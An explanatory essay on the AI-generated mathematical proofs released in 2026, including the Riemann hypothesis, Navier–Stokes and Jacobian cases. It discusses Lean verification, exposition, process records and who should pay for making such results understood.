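# Whether AI systems that produce research results should also explain them, and who pays for the interpretation

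## How machine-made results reach readers, and the question this raises

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce research results, and in mathematics a computer can often confirm such a result before any person understands it. In 2026 AI systems settled several of the best-known open problems in mathematics. Many of the proofs are nearly unreadable, and the most famous is computer code that no one has read in full. Mathematicians and AI companies now disagree about whether such results should come with an explanation, who should write it and who should pay for it.

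### From proof to textbook

Before the 2020s, anyone who found a mathematical proof also understood it, with a few computer-aided exceptions, because there was hardly any other way to find one. The profession built its rules on that fact. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), recommendations from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study, restates the main rule that a paper's authors should understand its argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it.

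The author writes up the proof and posts a preprint, a version of the paper that anyone can read before a journal has accepted it. She also sends it to a journal, whose editor asks referees (experts in the area, mostly unpaid) whether the argument is right and worth printing. Meanwhile she gives talks at other universities and answers questions. If the result matters, other people begin to use it. They find shorter proofs and work out which part of the argument was important. Eventually someone puts the result in a textbook, which can take decades.

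*Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), an essay by the Fields medallist Terence Tao, divides a result's path to readers into five stages: generating a proof, verifying it, writing it up, getting the community to digest and accept it, and "canonicalization", his word for the textbook stage. In that last stage a result receives "its right proof rather than its first proof" and a place among related results. Tao thinks this stage is the slowest and the most valuable. Part of his reason, given in the lecture behind the essay (summarized in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*), is that engineers and physicists want the textbook and do not dig through the latest journal papers.

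Results do not always pass through every stage. The mathematician David Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, recalls that his own best idea appeared as a preprint but never in a journal. People still had to digest it. Other researchers cited it dozens of times, and its definitions, which he considers the real innovation, ended up in a 700-page book whose authors filled in much of the missing groundwork.

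Along most of this path, nobody had to demand an explanation, because one came as a by-product of something else. A referee could check a proof only by following it, so an author who wanted the paper accepted had to write something a referee could follow. A speaker who did not understand her own argument would have been unable to answer the first good question. The textbook author had to explain the result to teach it to students. Tao notes that only the first of his five stages was ever an explicit goal of the community.

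The explanations were often poor. Tao reproduces a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, covered in frustrated notes that Tao wrote when he was younger, and says that struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought. Tao argues that human writing has a "natural friction" in which apologetic remarks or unusually careful lemmas (smaller results proved on the way to a larger one) mark where the author struggled, so readers know where to slow down. Readers could therefore learn something about where the difficulty lay even from a bad paper, if the person who wrote it understood the proof.

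### What a computer can check

Most of the AI systems at issue are large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Adam Marblestone, in Asterisk, describes the basic method as learning to imitate people from massive collections of data. Developers then train the models further to reason step by step. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes systems that, on research problems, pick a line of attack, split the problem into smaller claims and look for a proof of each. These systems make many attempts at once, and some AI agents supervise the rest.

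Such a system can write its proof in ordinary mathematical prose, but a chatbot's prose can be fluent without being correct. A formal proof comes with a guarantee of correctness. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could in principle do this by hand, but there are far too many steps, so mathematicians use a proof assistant, a program that reads a proof written in a special language and checks every step.

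Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, is the proof assistant most mathematicians choose. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes its main attraction as Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics that volunteers and researchers have already written in Lean. Hales reports that Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code from more than 700 contributors. Anyone writing a new formal proof can cite a theorem from Mathlib instead of proving it again.

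A very small theorem shows what the two kinds of proof look like. In words:

*Two plus two equals four.* Proof: by definition, 2 is 1 + 1, 3 is 2 + 1 and 4 is 3 + 1. Adding 1 + 1 to a number means adding 1 twice, so 2 + 2 = (2 + 1) + 1 = 3 + 1 = 4.

In Lean, in a version from Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, the same theorem takes one line:

```
theorem demo_honest : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
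```

The word after `theorem` is just a name. The statement comes between the colon and `:=`, and the proof comes after `:=`. Here the proof is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the rule that a thing equals itself. Lean computes both sides, gets the same number and accepts the proof. It would reject the proof if the 4 were a 5. The line is a complete proof. It doesn't show the definitions of 2, 3 and 4, which are the whole reason the theorem holds, but readers don't miss them in a theorem this small.

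Lean's kernel accepts or rejects each proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes it as a small trusted component that has to check every proof, so a mathematician can ignore where a proof came from. Even if the person or AI system that wrote it was careless or dishonest, a false proof will fail unless the kernel has a fault.

Kernels occasionally have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar produced a Lean "refutation" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple procedure on whole numbers. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) recounts that the proof was wrong but exploited a bug in the kernel, and that a second, independent checker accepted it too. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that by October Lean came with four additional kernels, one of which had a formal proof of its own consistency. A false proof is now much less likely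 to be accepted, because it would have to get past several separately written programs.

A more ordinary danger is that the formal statement doesn't match the intended theorem. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, no three positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, so it would do little harm, but a mistake that made the statement easier to prove than intended would let through a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it uses. This is usually a small job, but for a recent machine-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, Buzzard puts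 the crucial definitions at about 5,600 lines.

A formal proof spares people from reading the proof itself, and AI has made formal proofs much faster to produce. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour and was about 500,000 lines long. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had generated in 11 days. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a survey of AI's effect on mathematics, describes trust as moving from the referee to the Lean compiler.

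A referee had to understand the argument to check it. When a compiler does the checking instead, an author can get a result accepted as true without writing anything a reader could follow.

Training may widen the gap between producing results and explaining them. A proof checker can grade enormous numbers of attempts, and Marblestone describes how Google DeepMind used one, Lean, to train AlphaProof. Developers have no comparably reliable test of whether a reader has understood an explanation, and Tao calls exposition a much "fuzzier" target than verification. He expects AI writing to improve considerably, but as of August he found that it often dwelt on trivial points and rushed past the most novel part of an argument.

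### Four releases in 2026

- May: an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, on how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The result was correct, but Hulick (2026), in *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails*, reported that it challenged the norms by which mathematicians check proofs and credit ideas.
- September: OpenAI released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion can break down, with a write-up and a Lean version in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Two weeks later, according to Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, mathematicians said the solution was not telling them much.
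- October: OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems in a single day. The same month it announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of computer science. Mathematicians were still trying to digest the papers in November.
- November: Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, with the explanation of its ideas still to come.

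In August, Tao wrote that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that no human understood well enough to explain. About three months later, on the day of the Riemann release, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, *Transformation*, reported that experts were racing to verify the proof and that nobody yet understood its many steps.

### Three questions

People who argue about these releases often conflate three questions: whether an explanation should exist, who should produce it, and who should pay for it. When people found the proofs themselves, there was little reason to separate these questions. The author had an explanation because she had found the proof, and she wrote it down because she wanted the paper accepted. The work of explaining was shared among the author, who did it in her working time, unpaid referees, and later textbook writers,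 so no one was billed for it separately.

The advisory group keeps that arrangement of posting a preprint, submitting to a journal and giving talks for papers that some responsible mathematician fully understands. It writes separate rules for papers that nobody understands yet, and for those papers each of the three questions needs its own answer.

People can reasonably disagree about whether the release needs an explanation, because some want only to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true and others want the methods. Mathematicians have spent a century proving theorems that assume the hypothesis. All of those theorems became unconditional in November, and the certificate was enough for that. But Pagel points out that almost nobody had thought the hypothesis was false. She attributes much of the excitement to new links between branches of mathematics, which are probably somewhere in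 the code but cannot be used until someone finds them.

If an explanation should exist, the AI system could write it, or the company's own staff, or outside mathematicians who had no part in the result. AGMAI asks companies to have a model produce a conventional paper, with a friendly introduction and proper citations, before release. It assigns the deeper work of understanding to the mathematical community, and says that AI companies should not direct that work even when the results are theirs. Tao's rule of thumb is that a result should not be published if its authors cannot give a clear, expert-level talk on it. That would instead make whoever wants credit for the publication responsible for the explanation.

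The third answer need not follow from the second. The advisory group wants the companies to pay for the work without doing or controlling it, and existing nonprofit institutions to distribute the money. Someone could equally think that an explanation is worth having but that a company owes nothing more once it has given away a correct proof, which would leave the cost to the readers who want to understand it. OpenAI has agreed to cover at least part of the cost. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, its announcement of the October papers, it promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programs on understanding major AI results, and to improve the exposition in future releases.

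## What can be asked for: a check, an exposition, a record, a person who understands

People who complain that an AI company released a result without explaining it can mean four different things. A company can address one of these complaints without addressing the other three.

- A *certificate* is evidence that a result is correct, which anyone can check without understanding why it is true. A Lean proof is one.
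- An *exposition* is an account, written for people, of what the result says and why it holds.
- A *process record* is an account of how someone found the result: the model, the prompts, the human help, the time and cost, and the attempts that failed.
- A *responsible human* is a named person who understands the result and answers for its correctness and its citations.

### Each one without the others

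Suppose an unsigned note gives two whole numbers whose product is a 300-digit number that nobody had managed to factor. A computer can confirm this instantly by multiplying them. The note is a certificate on its own, with no explanation or method, but anyone who only wanted the factors now has them. A Lean file from an anonymous account would serve the same purpose for a theorem, once someone had read the statement.

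Certificate and exposition are harder to separate when a person writes the formal proof. *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (2026), a Proofs and Prompts essay by the Mathlib maintainer Filippo Nuccio, argues that people who formalise mathematics understand it better as a result, and that this understanding is the content of what they produce. That seems right for someone who spends months choosing definitions that other people can build on, but it is much less clear for code that a machine generated in a few days and nobody has read.

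An exposition can come without a check, a record or a person who understands. A student might ask a chatbot why some theorem holds and get eight clear pages built around one good idea. Nobody has checked the pages, she didn't save the conversation, and no mathematician vouches for them. She may still have learned the idea, which can be right even if a step in the middle is wrong, but she may also have learned a convincing reason for something false.

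Lehalle (2026), in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, asks more of an exposition than the idea behind the proof. He argues that a paper also conveys why its author chose the problem and what reasoning led to the result, and that machine-generated formal scripts convey neither. He proposes splitting a proof into pieces and working out which axioms each piece depends on. The weak links are places where someone could strengthen the result, and the strong links are pieces someone could carry over to another theory.

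Suppose a hobbyist posts the full transcript of a three-day session with a model. The model's last message contains a claimed proof, which the hobbyist admits he doesn't follow and nobody has checked. Readers have only a process record. They can't rely on the theorem, but they can copy the method and see how much the hobbyist contributed and the date each idea appeared.

A responsible human may be available without a check, an exposition or a record. For example, a number theorist might tell her colleagues that she has proved a lemma, understands it and will stand behind it, but hasn't written it up and can't say how she came to it. Her colleagues can still ask her questions, which can be more useful than having a text. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, describes a real case. Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician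 at New York University, had just released three papers on fluid equations, written with a lot of AI help and formalized in Lean. By their own account, the proofs began as "the worst writeup we had ever seen in the history of mathematics", and they had not finished rewriting them. Buckmaster explained the main ideas to Tao in a half-hour phone call. Tao then summarized the strategy for his own readers, though he said he still had more to digest.

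### Proofs that show that, and proofs that show why

An exposition is supposed to explain why a result holds, which a correct proof may not do. Aristotle distinguished demonstrating that something is so from demonstrating why it is so. The philosopher Paolo Mancosu has traced the long debate over whether mathematical proofs can explain why their results hold.

A short theorem can illustrate the differences between a check, an exposition, a record and a person who understands. The whole numbers from 1 to *n* add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2, so the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050.

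*Proof by induction.* For *n* = 1 the formula gives 1, which is correct. If the formula is correct for some *n*, then adding the next number gives *n*(*n* + 1)/2 + (*n* + 1) = (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/2, which is the formula with *n* + 1 in place of *n*. So the formula holds for 1, then for 2, then for 3, and so on.

*Proof by pairing.* Write the numbers from 1 to *n* in a row, and again backwards underneath. Every column adds up to *n* + 1, because each step to the right adds one to the top number and takes one from the bottom. There are *n* columns, so the two rows together add up to *n*(*n* + 1), and one row adds up to half of that.

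Both proofs are complete, and a proof checker would accept either. But you need the formula before you can start the induction proof, and the proof gives no hint of how anyone found it.

In the 1978 article *Mathematical Explanation*, the philosopher Mark Steiner tried to identify what makes the better proof explanatory. He proposed that such a proof relies on a characterizing property of something in the theorem, and lets a reader see that the result depends on this property and how it changes when the property does. The pairing proof relies on the numbers being evenly spaced, so it also works for 3 + 7 + 11 + 15, where each column adds up to 18 and the total is half of 4 × 18, or 36. It fails for the squares 1, 4 and 9, where the columns add up to 10, 8 and 10. Induction would require guessing a new formula for each list.

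Philosophers have not agreed on Steiner's definition. Johannes Hafner and Mancosu tested it in 2005 on a proof that the analyst Alfred Pringsheim had presented as explanatory, and concluded that the definition didn't fit. In 1987, Michael Resnik and David Kushner had doubted that any proof is explanatory in itself, apart from the question a reader brings to it. If they are right, a company can't answer every reader by attaching a single explanation to a release, since an engineer and a number theorist will have different questions.

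The induction proof also shows that readers can easily follow every line of a text without learning why the result is true. A company could therefore honestly say that its model had written a clear paper, even if mathematicians had learned nothing from it.

### Understanding a program

Programmers have always had to make sense of code that other people wrote, and Letovsky (2026) thinks their experience applies to proofs. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, he revisits his 1980s doctoral thesis on what it means to understand a program. For the thesis, he analysed transcripts of programmers thinking aloud while they did maintenance work, and built a system that recognised "motifs", familiar patterns that turn up in many programs.

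When experienced programmers see a loop that compares each number in a list with the largest so far and keeps the larger, they recognise "find the maximum" and stop reading line by line. Letovsky's system did something similar. It translated a program into lambda calculus, a minimal notation for computations, and looked for motifs from a library. It replaced each one it found with what was in effect a call to a named subroutine. He hoped the rewritten program would be shorter and easier to understand, because it consisted of things a reader already knew. A motif may not be recognisable in the program as written, so the system might have to search through many equivalent versions to find one.

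Logicians have known for decades that proofs and programs correspond closely, and Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Letovsky therefore suggests that a machine's proof may have equivalent versions that are much easier for people to understand, and that size is one way to recognise them. He measures size relative to a shared library, so the definition of a concept already in Mathlib doesn't count towards a proof's size. A proof also shrinks when its author notices a repeated argument and gives it a name. An AI system that never introduces such definitions will write proofs that are longer and harder to read than they need to be.

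This is a useful account of one thing that goes wrong in machine-written proofs, and its great advantage is that a computer can measure size. But size doesn't show whether a proof explains why its result is true. Both proofs about adding up the numbers from 1 to *n* are a few lines long, so their lengths don't help in choosing one for a textbook. Letovsky says that he has used "comprehensible" and "insightful" loosely, as if they meant the same thing, and that they may need separating.

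### A counterexample that takes minutes to check

In July 2026 an AI-assisted result on the Jacobian conjecture tested the difference between a short result and an explained one. The conjecture concerns maps that use only polynomials to take a point with *n* complex coordinates to another such point. The Jacobian of such a map is a determinant made from its derivatives. Near any point where the Jacobian is not zero, the map is one-to-one, so it sends different points to different places. The conjecture was that if the Jacobian is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map is one-to-one and another polynomial map undoes it.

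Alpöge announced that this was false in a casual post on X, which supplied the title of Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. The counterexample is a single map in three dimensions:

```
F(x, y, z) = ( (1+xy)³z + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy),
               y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy),
               2x − 3x²y − x³z )
```

The map's Jacobian is −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). A patient student can confirm both facts by hand, so the formula needs no separate certificate. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) nevertheless checked it in Isabelle, another proof assistant, on the day of the announcement. They report that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map.

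This result does about as well as possible on Letovsky's measure because it is only three lines long. But Tao (2026) points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that it looks like a miracle. The Jacobian of such a map could have degree as high as 18, in which case 1,329 coefficients must all be zero, while a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Checking the result shows that these terms cancel but doesn't explain why.

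Other people had already found a geometric explanation when Tao wrote his post, a day after the announcement. He wanted a version with as few miracles as possible and little algebraic geometry. The full argument, on his blog What's new, starts from multiplying polynomials, which is taught in school.

1. Take a linear polynomial *L* = *as* + *bt* and a quadratic one *Q* = *cs*² + *dst* + *et*², and multiply them to get a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three different linear factors, and any one of the three could have been *L*. So three different pairs (*L*, *Q*) give the same cubic, and multiplication is a three-to-one map.
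2. There is also a dull way to get the same product, which is to double *L* and halve *Q*. Tao rules this out by fixing a quantity called the resultant at 1. The resultant is zero exactly when *L* and *Q* have a root in common, so fixing it at 1 also keeps the root of *L* away from the roots of *Q*.
3. Because the roots stay apart, a small change to *L* and *Q* can't cause confusion over which root of the cubic came from *L*. The map is therefore one-to-one locally, even though it is three-to-one overall.
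4. The pairs still form a four-dimensional space of the wrong shape. Tao cuts it down to three dimensions by allowing only cubics in which the coefficient of *s*²*t* is 1. The pairs that remain turn out to be ordinary three-dimensional space in disguise. Writing the multiplication map in ordinary coordinates gives Alpöge's formula, up to trivial changes of variable.

The 1,329 cancellations now have an explanation. A map that is locally one-to-one has a Jacobian that is never zero, and over the complex numbers a polynomial that is never zero must be constant. The three colliding points also have an explanation, since they correspond to the three ways of picking one linear factor out of *t*(*s* − *t*/2)(*s* + *t*/2).

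One coincidence in Tao's construction remains unexplained. Of the essentially three ways to make the cut in step 4, only one gives ordinary space. Tao checks this by calculation and writes that he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it. Explanation is evidently a matter of degree. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, also tried to explain the formula but got less far. They account for which combinations of variables appear in it but leave its coefficients as an open problem, whereas Tao's construction produces them.

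Tao's post is many times longer than the formula, which is evidence against judging insight by length. A defender of compression could reply that the post mostly uses standard tools, and that its length will be justified if the same construction yields other counterexamples. That may be so, but the test would then depend on how much future mathematics an idea shortens, which nobody can measure on the day of release.

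The Jacobian release therefore had an excellent certificate but at first no exposition, which outsiders supplied within about a day. The case also shows that someone can meet one part of the definition of a responsible human without meeting the other, since anyone who had done the calculation could answer for the formula's correctness without understanding it. Outsiders couldn't supply the process record. In September an anonymous commenter on a mathematics blog complained that Alpöge had released no prompts or transcripts for this and several other results.

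### Woit's proposal

Peter Woit, of Columbia University's mathematics department, published the blog post *A Modest Proposal* on 9 September, the day after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. Woit (2026) wrote that mathematicians had been asking whether such proofs were correct or understandable but had neglected the question "exactly how was this done?" He proposed that mathematics borrow a rule from experimental science, where a physicist who publishes a result also has to describe the apparatus. Someone who uses AI agents to prove a theorem should likewise describe in detail how the agents were used, including the prompts, their dates and the training data.

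In experimental science, the best-known reason for the rule is that it lets other people repeat the experiment. Woit says this matters little in mathematics, where people can check the proof. He argues instead that mathematicians could adopt and improve methods that work, and could treat a result that came from typing "solve problem X" differently from one that took original human work. A dated record would also help settle who did what first, which by then had become a bitter question.

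The quarrel was over a method for making fluid equations break down, which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, had spent several years developing. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they add up infinitely many well-behaved layers of flow until the total has a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite. In their construction, the outside force driving the fluid was too rough for the Millennium Prize rules, which require a smooth one. Buckmaster and Alpöge worked on this obstacle for about a year with the help of several companies' models, including OpenAI's. By 22 August they had a Lean-verified proof with a smooth force for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. They wanted to write it up properly, but word reached OpenAI, and just before midnight on 7 September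 the pair released what they had. Buckmaster described one of the three papers as "AI slop" and apologised for it.

About 12 hours later, OpenAI announced a proof for the full Navier–Stokes equations with a smooth force. OpenAI says it began work on 1 September after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and later realised that the rumour concerned Alpöge and Buckmaster. It gave the pair priority on the Euler equations with a force and claimed priority on Navier–Stokes for itself. According to Quanta Magazine, Buckmaster's statement appears to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have benefited from the work he and Alpöge had done using the company's models. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of that work before its release. It says de-identified data from the pair's usage is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it cannot rule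 this out. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told reporters that the company had not used the pair's prompts or proofs. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method to the pair's, but that its solution of an Euler problem was quite different.

OpenAI described the run in some detail, so Woit was too harsh when he wrote that announcements like this one had come "with no information at all about how the result was achieved". OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to find a breakdown under a smooth force. A group of nearly 100 agents first solved an Euler problem with no outside force, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution, and used its Codex system to pass useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents had the proof about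 88 hours after the start, and the Lean version took another 17 hours.

This account was already more informative than OpenAI's first one, which, according to Buckmaster, was that the model had simply been given the problem statement. It leaves out the prompts, which OpenAI says it offered to show the pair, and, as Woit noted in an update, where the rumours came from. The paper's title page gives "OPENAI" as the only author. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay signed "A worried Belgian researcher", objects that this makes it impossible to tell the company's researchers from its agents, or to see where the strategy came from. So the most prominent AI proof of the summer came with a Lean certificate, a write-up that does not quite match it, part of a process record, and no individual author to answer for it.

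A full record would have settled only part of the dispute. Dated prompts would show whether anyone at OpenAI steered the agents towards a smooth force after hearing the rumour, but not whether the pair's earlier sessions had influenced the model in training. Woit concedes that training data will make priority hard to sort out. The complete logs would not explain the proof either. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) while solving Navier–Stokes, and a person reading day and night would need roughly seven centuries to read them.

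### Do people ask this of each other?

The main objection came from commenters on Woit's post. Andrew pointed out that nobody asks human mathematicians how an idea came to them, and that the answer would be useless anyway. He imagined one who fills notebooks for years and then has the decisive thought while taking out the bins. Michael Bussmann added that outsiders can rarely repeat the work in experimental physics papers either, since hardly anyone can rebuild a particle collider. A human author who stated the problem, cited earlier work and proved every step would have met all the profession's standards, even if they attributed the idea to an epiphany in the shower. Bussmann asked why mathematicians "demand more of an LLM than of our fellow humans".

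Woit replied to Andrew, "This isn't about reproducibility." He wrote that mathematicians have powerful new research tools, and that both individuals and the community need to know how people got results with them to decide how to respond.

That reply is a good reason to want records now, while the tools are unfamiliar, but a much weaker reason to demand them forever or to reject a correct proof that comes without one. Another commenter, George, asked whether someone who posts a counterexample that everyone can verify is obliged to say how he found it. For the Jacobian map, it is hard to see why he would be if the only concern is whether the result is true. A record would mainly help people looking for another counterexample, such as one in two dimensions, where the conjecture is still open.

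But the comparison with human authors is less favourable to the companies than Andrew and Bussmann suggest. Nobody can hand over a transcript of her own thinking, while an AI company can keep its prompts and logs at little cost. And mathematicians do ask each other whose ideas went into a result. An author who took her key step from a colleague's unpublished talk has to say so, though the colleague has little recourse if she doesn't. In the same thread, the mathematician Peter Shor described a case in which someone mentioned a problem and a general approach to a researcher at another university, who soon afterwards posted a paper with a similar result, and there wasn't much anyone could do to set the record straight.

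## The Riemann hypothesis proof: checked within days, explained slowly

Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November with only a short note and a very large amount of Lean code, whereas OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came with a paper. Other people confirmed within a day that Alpöge's code proves the hypothesis. Explaining the proof has taken longer, and the guides that appeared over the next two weeks were incomplete or unchecked.

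### What the hypothesis states

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function. Dunn Lab's *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (2026), an explainer that Claude Fable 5.2 wrote for a Yale researcher, starts with a sum. Once you have chosen a number *s*, each whole number *n* contributes the fraction 1/*n*ˢ, and zeta is the total of these fractions:

ζ(*s*) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + ⋯

At *s* = 2 the total is π²/6, or about 1.645. Leonhard Euler noticed that you can get the same total by multiplying, with one factor for each prime number:

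ζ(*s*) = 1/(1 − 2⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 3⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 5⁻ˢ) × ⋯

This works because each whole number can be built by multiplying primes in only one way. The factor for 2 equals the sum of the fractions for 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the factor for 3 does the same for 1, 3, 9 and so on. Multiplying all the factors together gives the fraction for each whole number once, so facts about zeta are also facts about primes.

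The sum is finite only when *s* is bigger than 1, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to every complex number except 1. A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part, so it corresponds to a point on a plane. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on (the trivial zeros) and at infinitely many other points. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that these other points all have real part ½, which would put them on a single vertical line.

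Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the hypothesis, if true, gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes can be from its expected value. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard estimate is about 78,628, or 130 too high. Under the hypothesis, the error can't be more than about 550.

### A four-page note and 175,187 files

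Alpöge's note ran to four pages, and the Lean code to 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more Lean than humans have ever written. The code also proves the same result for Dirichlet *L*-functions, relatives of zeta that mathematicians use to study the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, ...

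One of Alpöge's two reasons for not including a paper was that the prose versions Claude had produced were unreadable. He wrote that they ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that the first theorem began with the observation that a number other than ½ must be either more or less than ½. In *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Landymore (2026) quotes him as saying it would be inappropriate to post such a "massive unreadable travesty of 'slop'".

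Someone who read 50 pages a day, which is very fast for mathematics, and worked 250 days a year would need 20 years to read 250,000 pages.

Three days later, Alpöge apologised and said that the page count had been a joke. 自由時報's *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026), a report from Taiwan, adds that he hadn't made the pages up, but that such long-winded text was never suitable as a proof. In the post Landymore quotes, he wrote that he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, so he had decided to "lengthmaxx". The figure is therefore a poor guide to how much explanation the proof needs. Landymore gives the true length as 60,000 pages, apparently by mistake, since VnExpress' *Trò đùa của nhà nghiên cứu Anthropic gây phẫn nộ giới toán* (2026) connects that number to an earlier joke of Alpöge's about a different problem. According to Scott Armstrong, a mathematician at Sorbonne University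 cited by VnExpress, the page count can go up tenfold if an AI agent argues in Lean and then has to translate the result into ordinary language.

The other reason was that Alpöge didn't yet understand the whole proof. He had guided Claude towards the right setting, but Claude had done much of the rest, and he wrote that he had little mastery of some of the mathematics. He released the proof anyway because he couldn't bear to wait any longer. He said he intended to understand the argument, give talks about it and write it up properly. According to 自由時報, he later said that he had once taken almost ten years to write up some theorems from his student days and hoped to be more responsible this time.

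So the release had a certificate and a named author who could not yet explain all of the proof. The note also included part of a process record, a rough timeline Claude had compiled of the main steps from early October onward.

### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask before believing a claim that a theorem "is checked in Lean". He was mainly thinking of OpenAI's October papers, about 45% of which came with Lean code. He wrote that for many of those papers nobody had yet done these tests systematically, though he had no reason to expect any of them to fail. For the Riemann hypothesis proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four questions by the day after the release.

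The formal statement often doesn't match the theorem in words. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed it did. One of those papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary from section 5. Even an attempt at a full statement can be hard to check. A recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions.

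The Riemann hypothesis was a much easier case, because experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement of it before there was any proof to argue about.

Checking that the code compiles means running Lean on every file and getting no errors, which takes powerful hardware for a project this large. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on his own machine, he ran out of memory. He would not comment on the result until Anthropic lent him a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also isolated the code from the rest of his machine, since unfamiliar AI-generated code could in theory delete his files.

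*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland at MIT was the first to compile the Riemann code, followed by Simon DeDeo at Carnegie Mellon. By the next day dozens of people had compiled it, and all of them had obtained the same raw proof file.

Lean can accept code that doesn't prove the statement it appears to prove. Any of the proof's 175,187 files could change what a symbol means, so that the last line looks like the Riemann hypothesis but states something trivial. A file could also introduce a new axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, and that axiom could assume what needed proving. To rule out a changed definition, volunteers wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib. They then used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

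Lean's documentation for Comparator, one of these tools, lists the conditions under which the tool's guarantee holds, including that the kernel is correct. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own check of the axioms with the help of Claude Code. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

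After July's false refutation of the Collatz conjecture, it was reasonable to worry that the proof exploited a bug in the kernel. Lean's release notes describe several kernel bugs, some of which could also let an invalid proof past Comparator unless people ran an outside checker as well. If one kernel accepts a proof and a separately written one rejects it, at least one of them has a bug that might otherwise have gone unnoticed, which is a good reason for Lean (2026) to let anyone build and submit a kernel.

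The Riemann proof passed Lean's official kernel and several others written in different programming languages. One of them, nanoda, checked 1,484,729 declarations in Rubinstein's run without an error. Two more, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof if ordinary set theory is consistent. The volunteers ran the kernels on an exported copy that contained only the proof, so malicious code in Alpöge's files could not have interfered.

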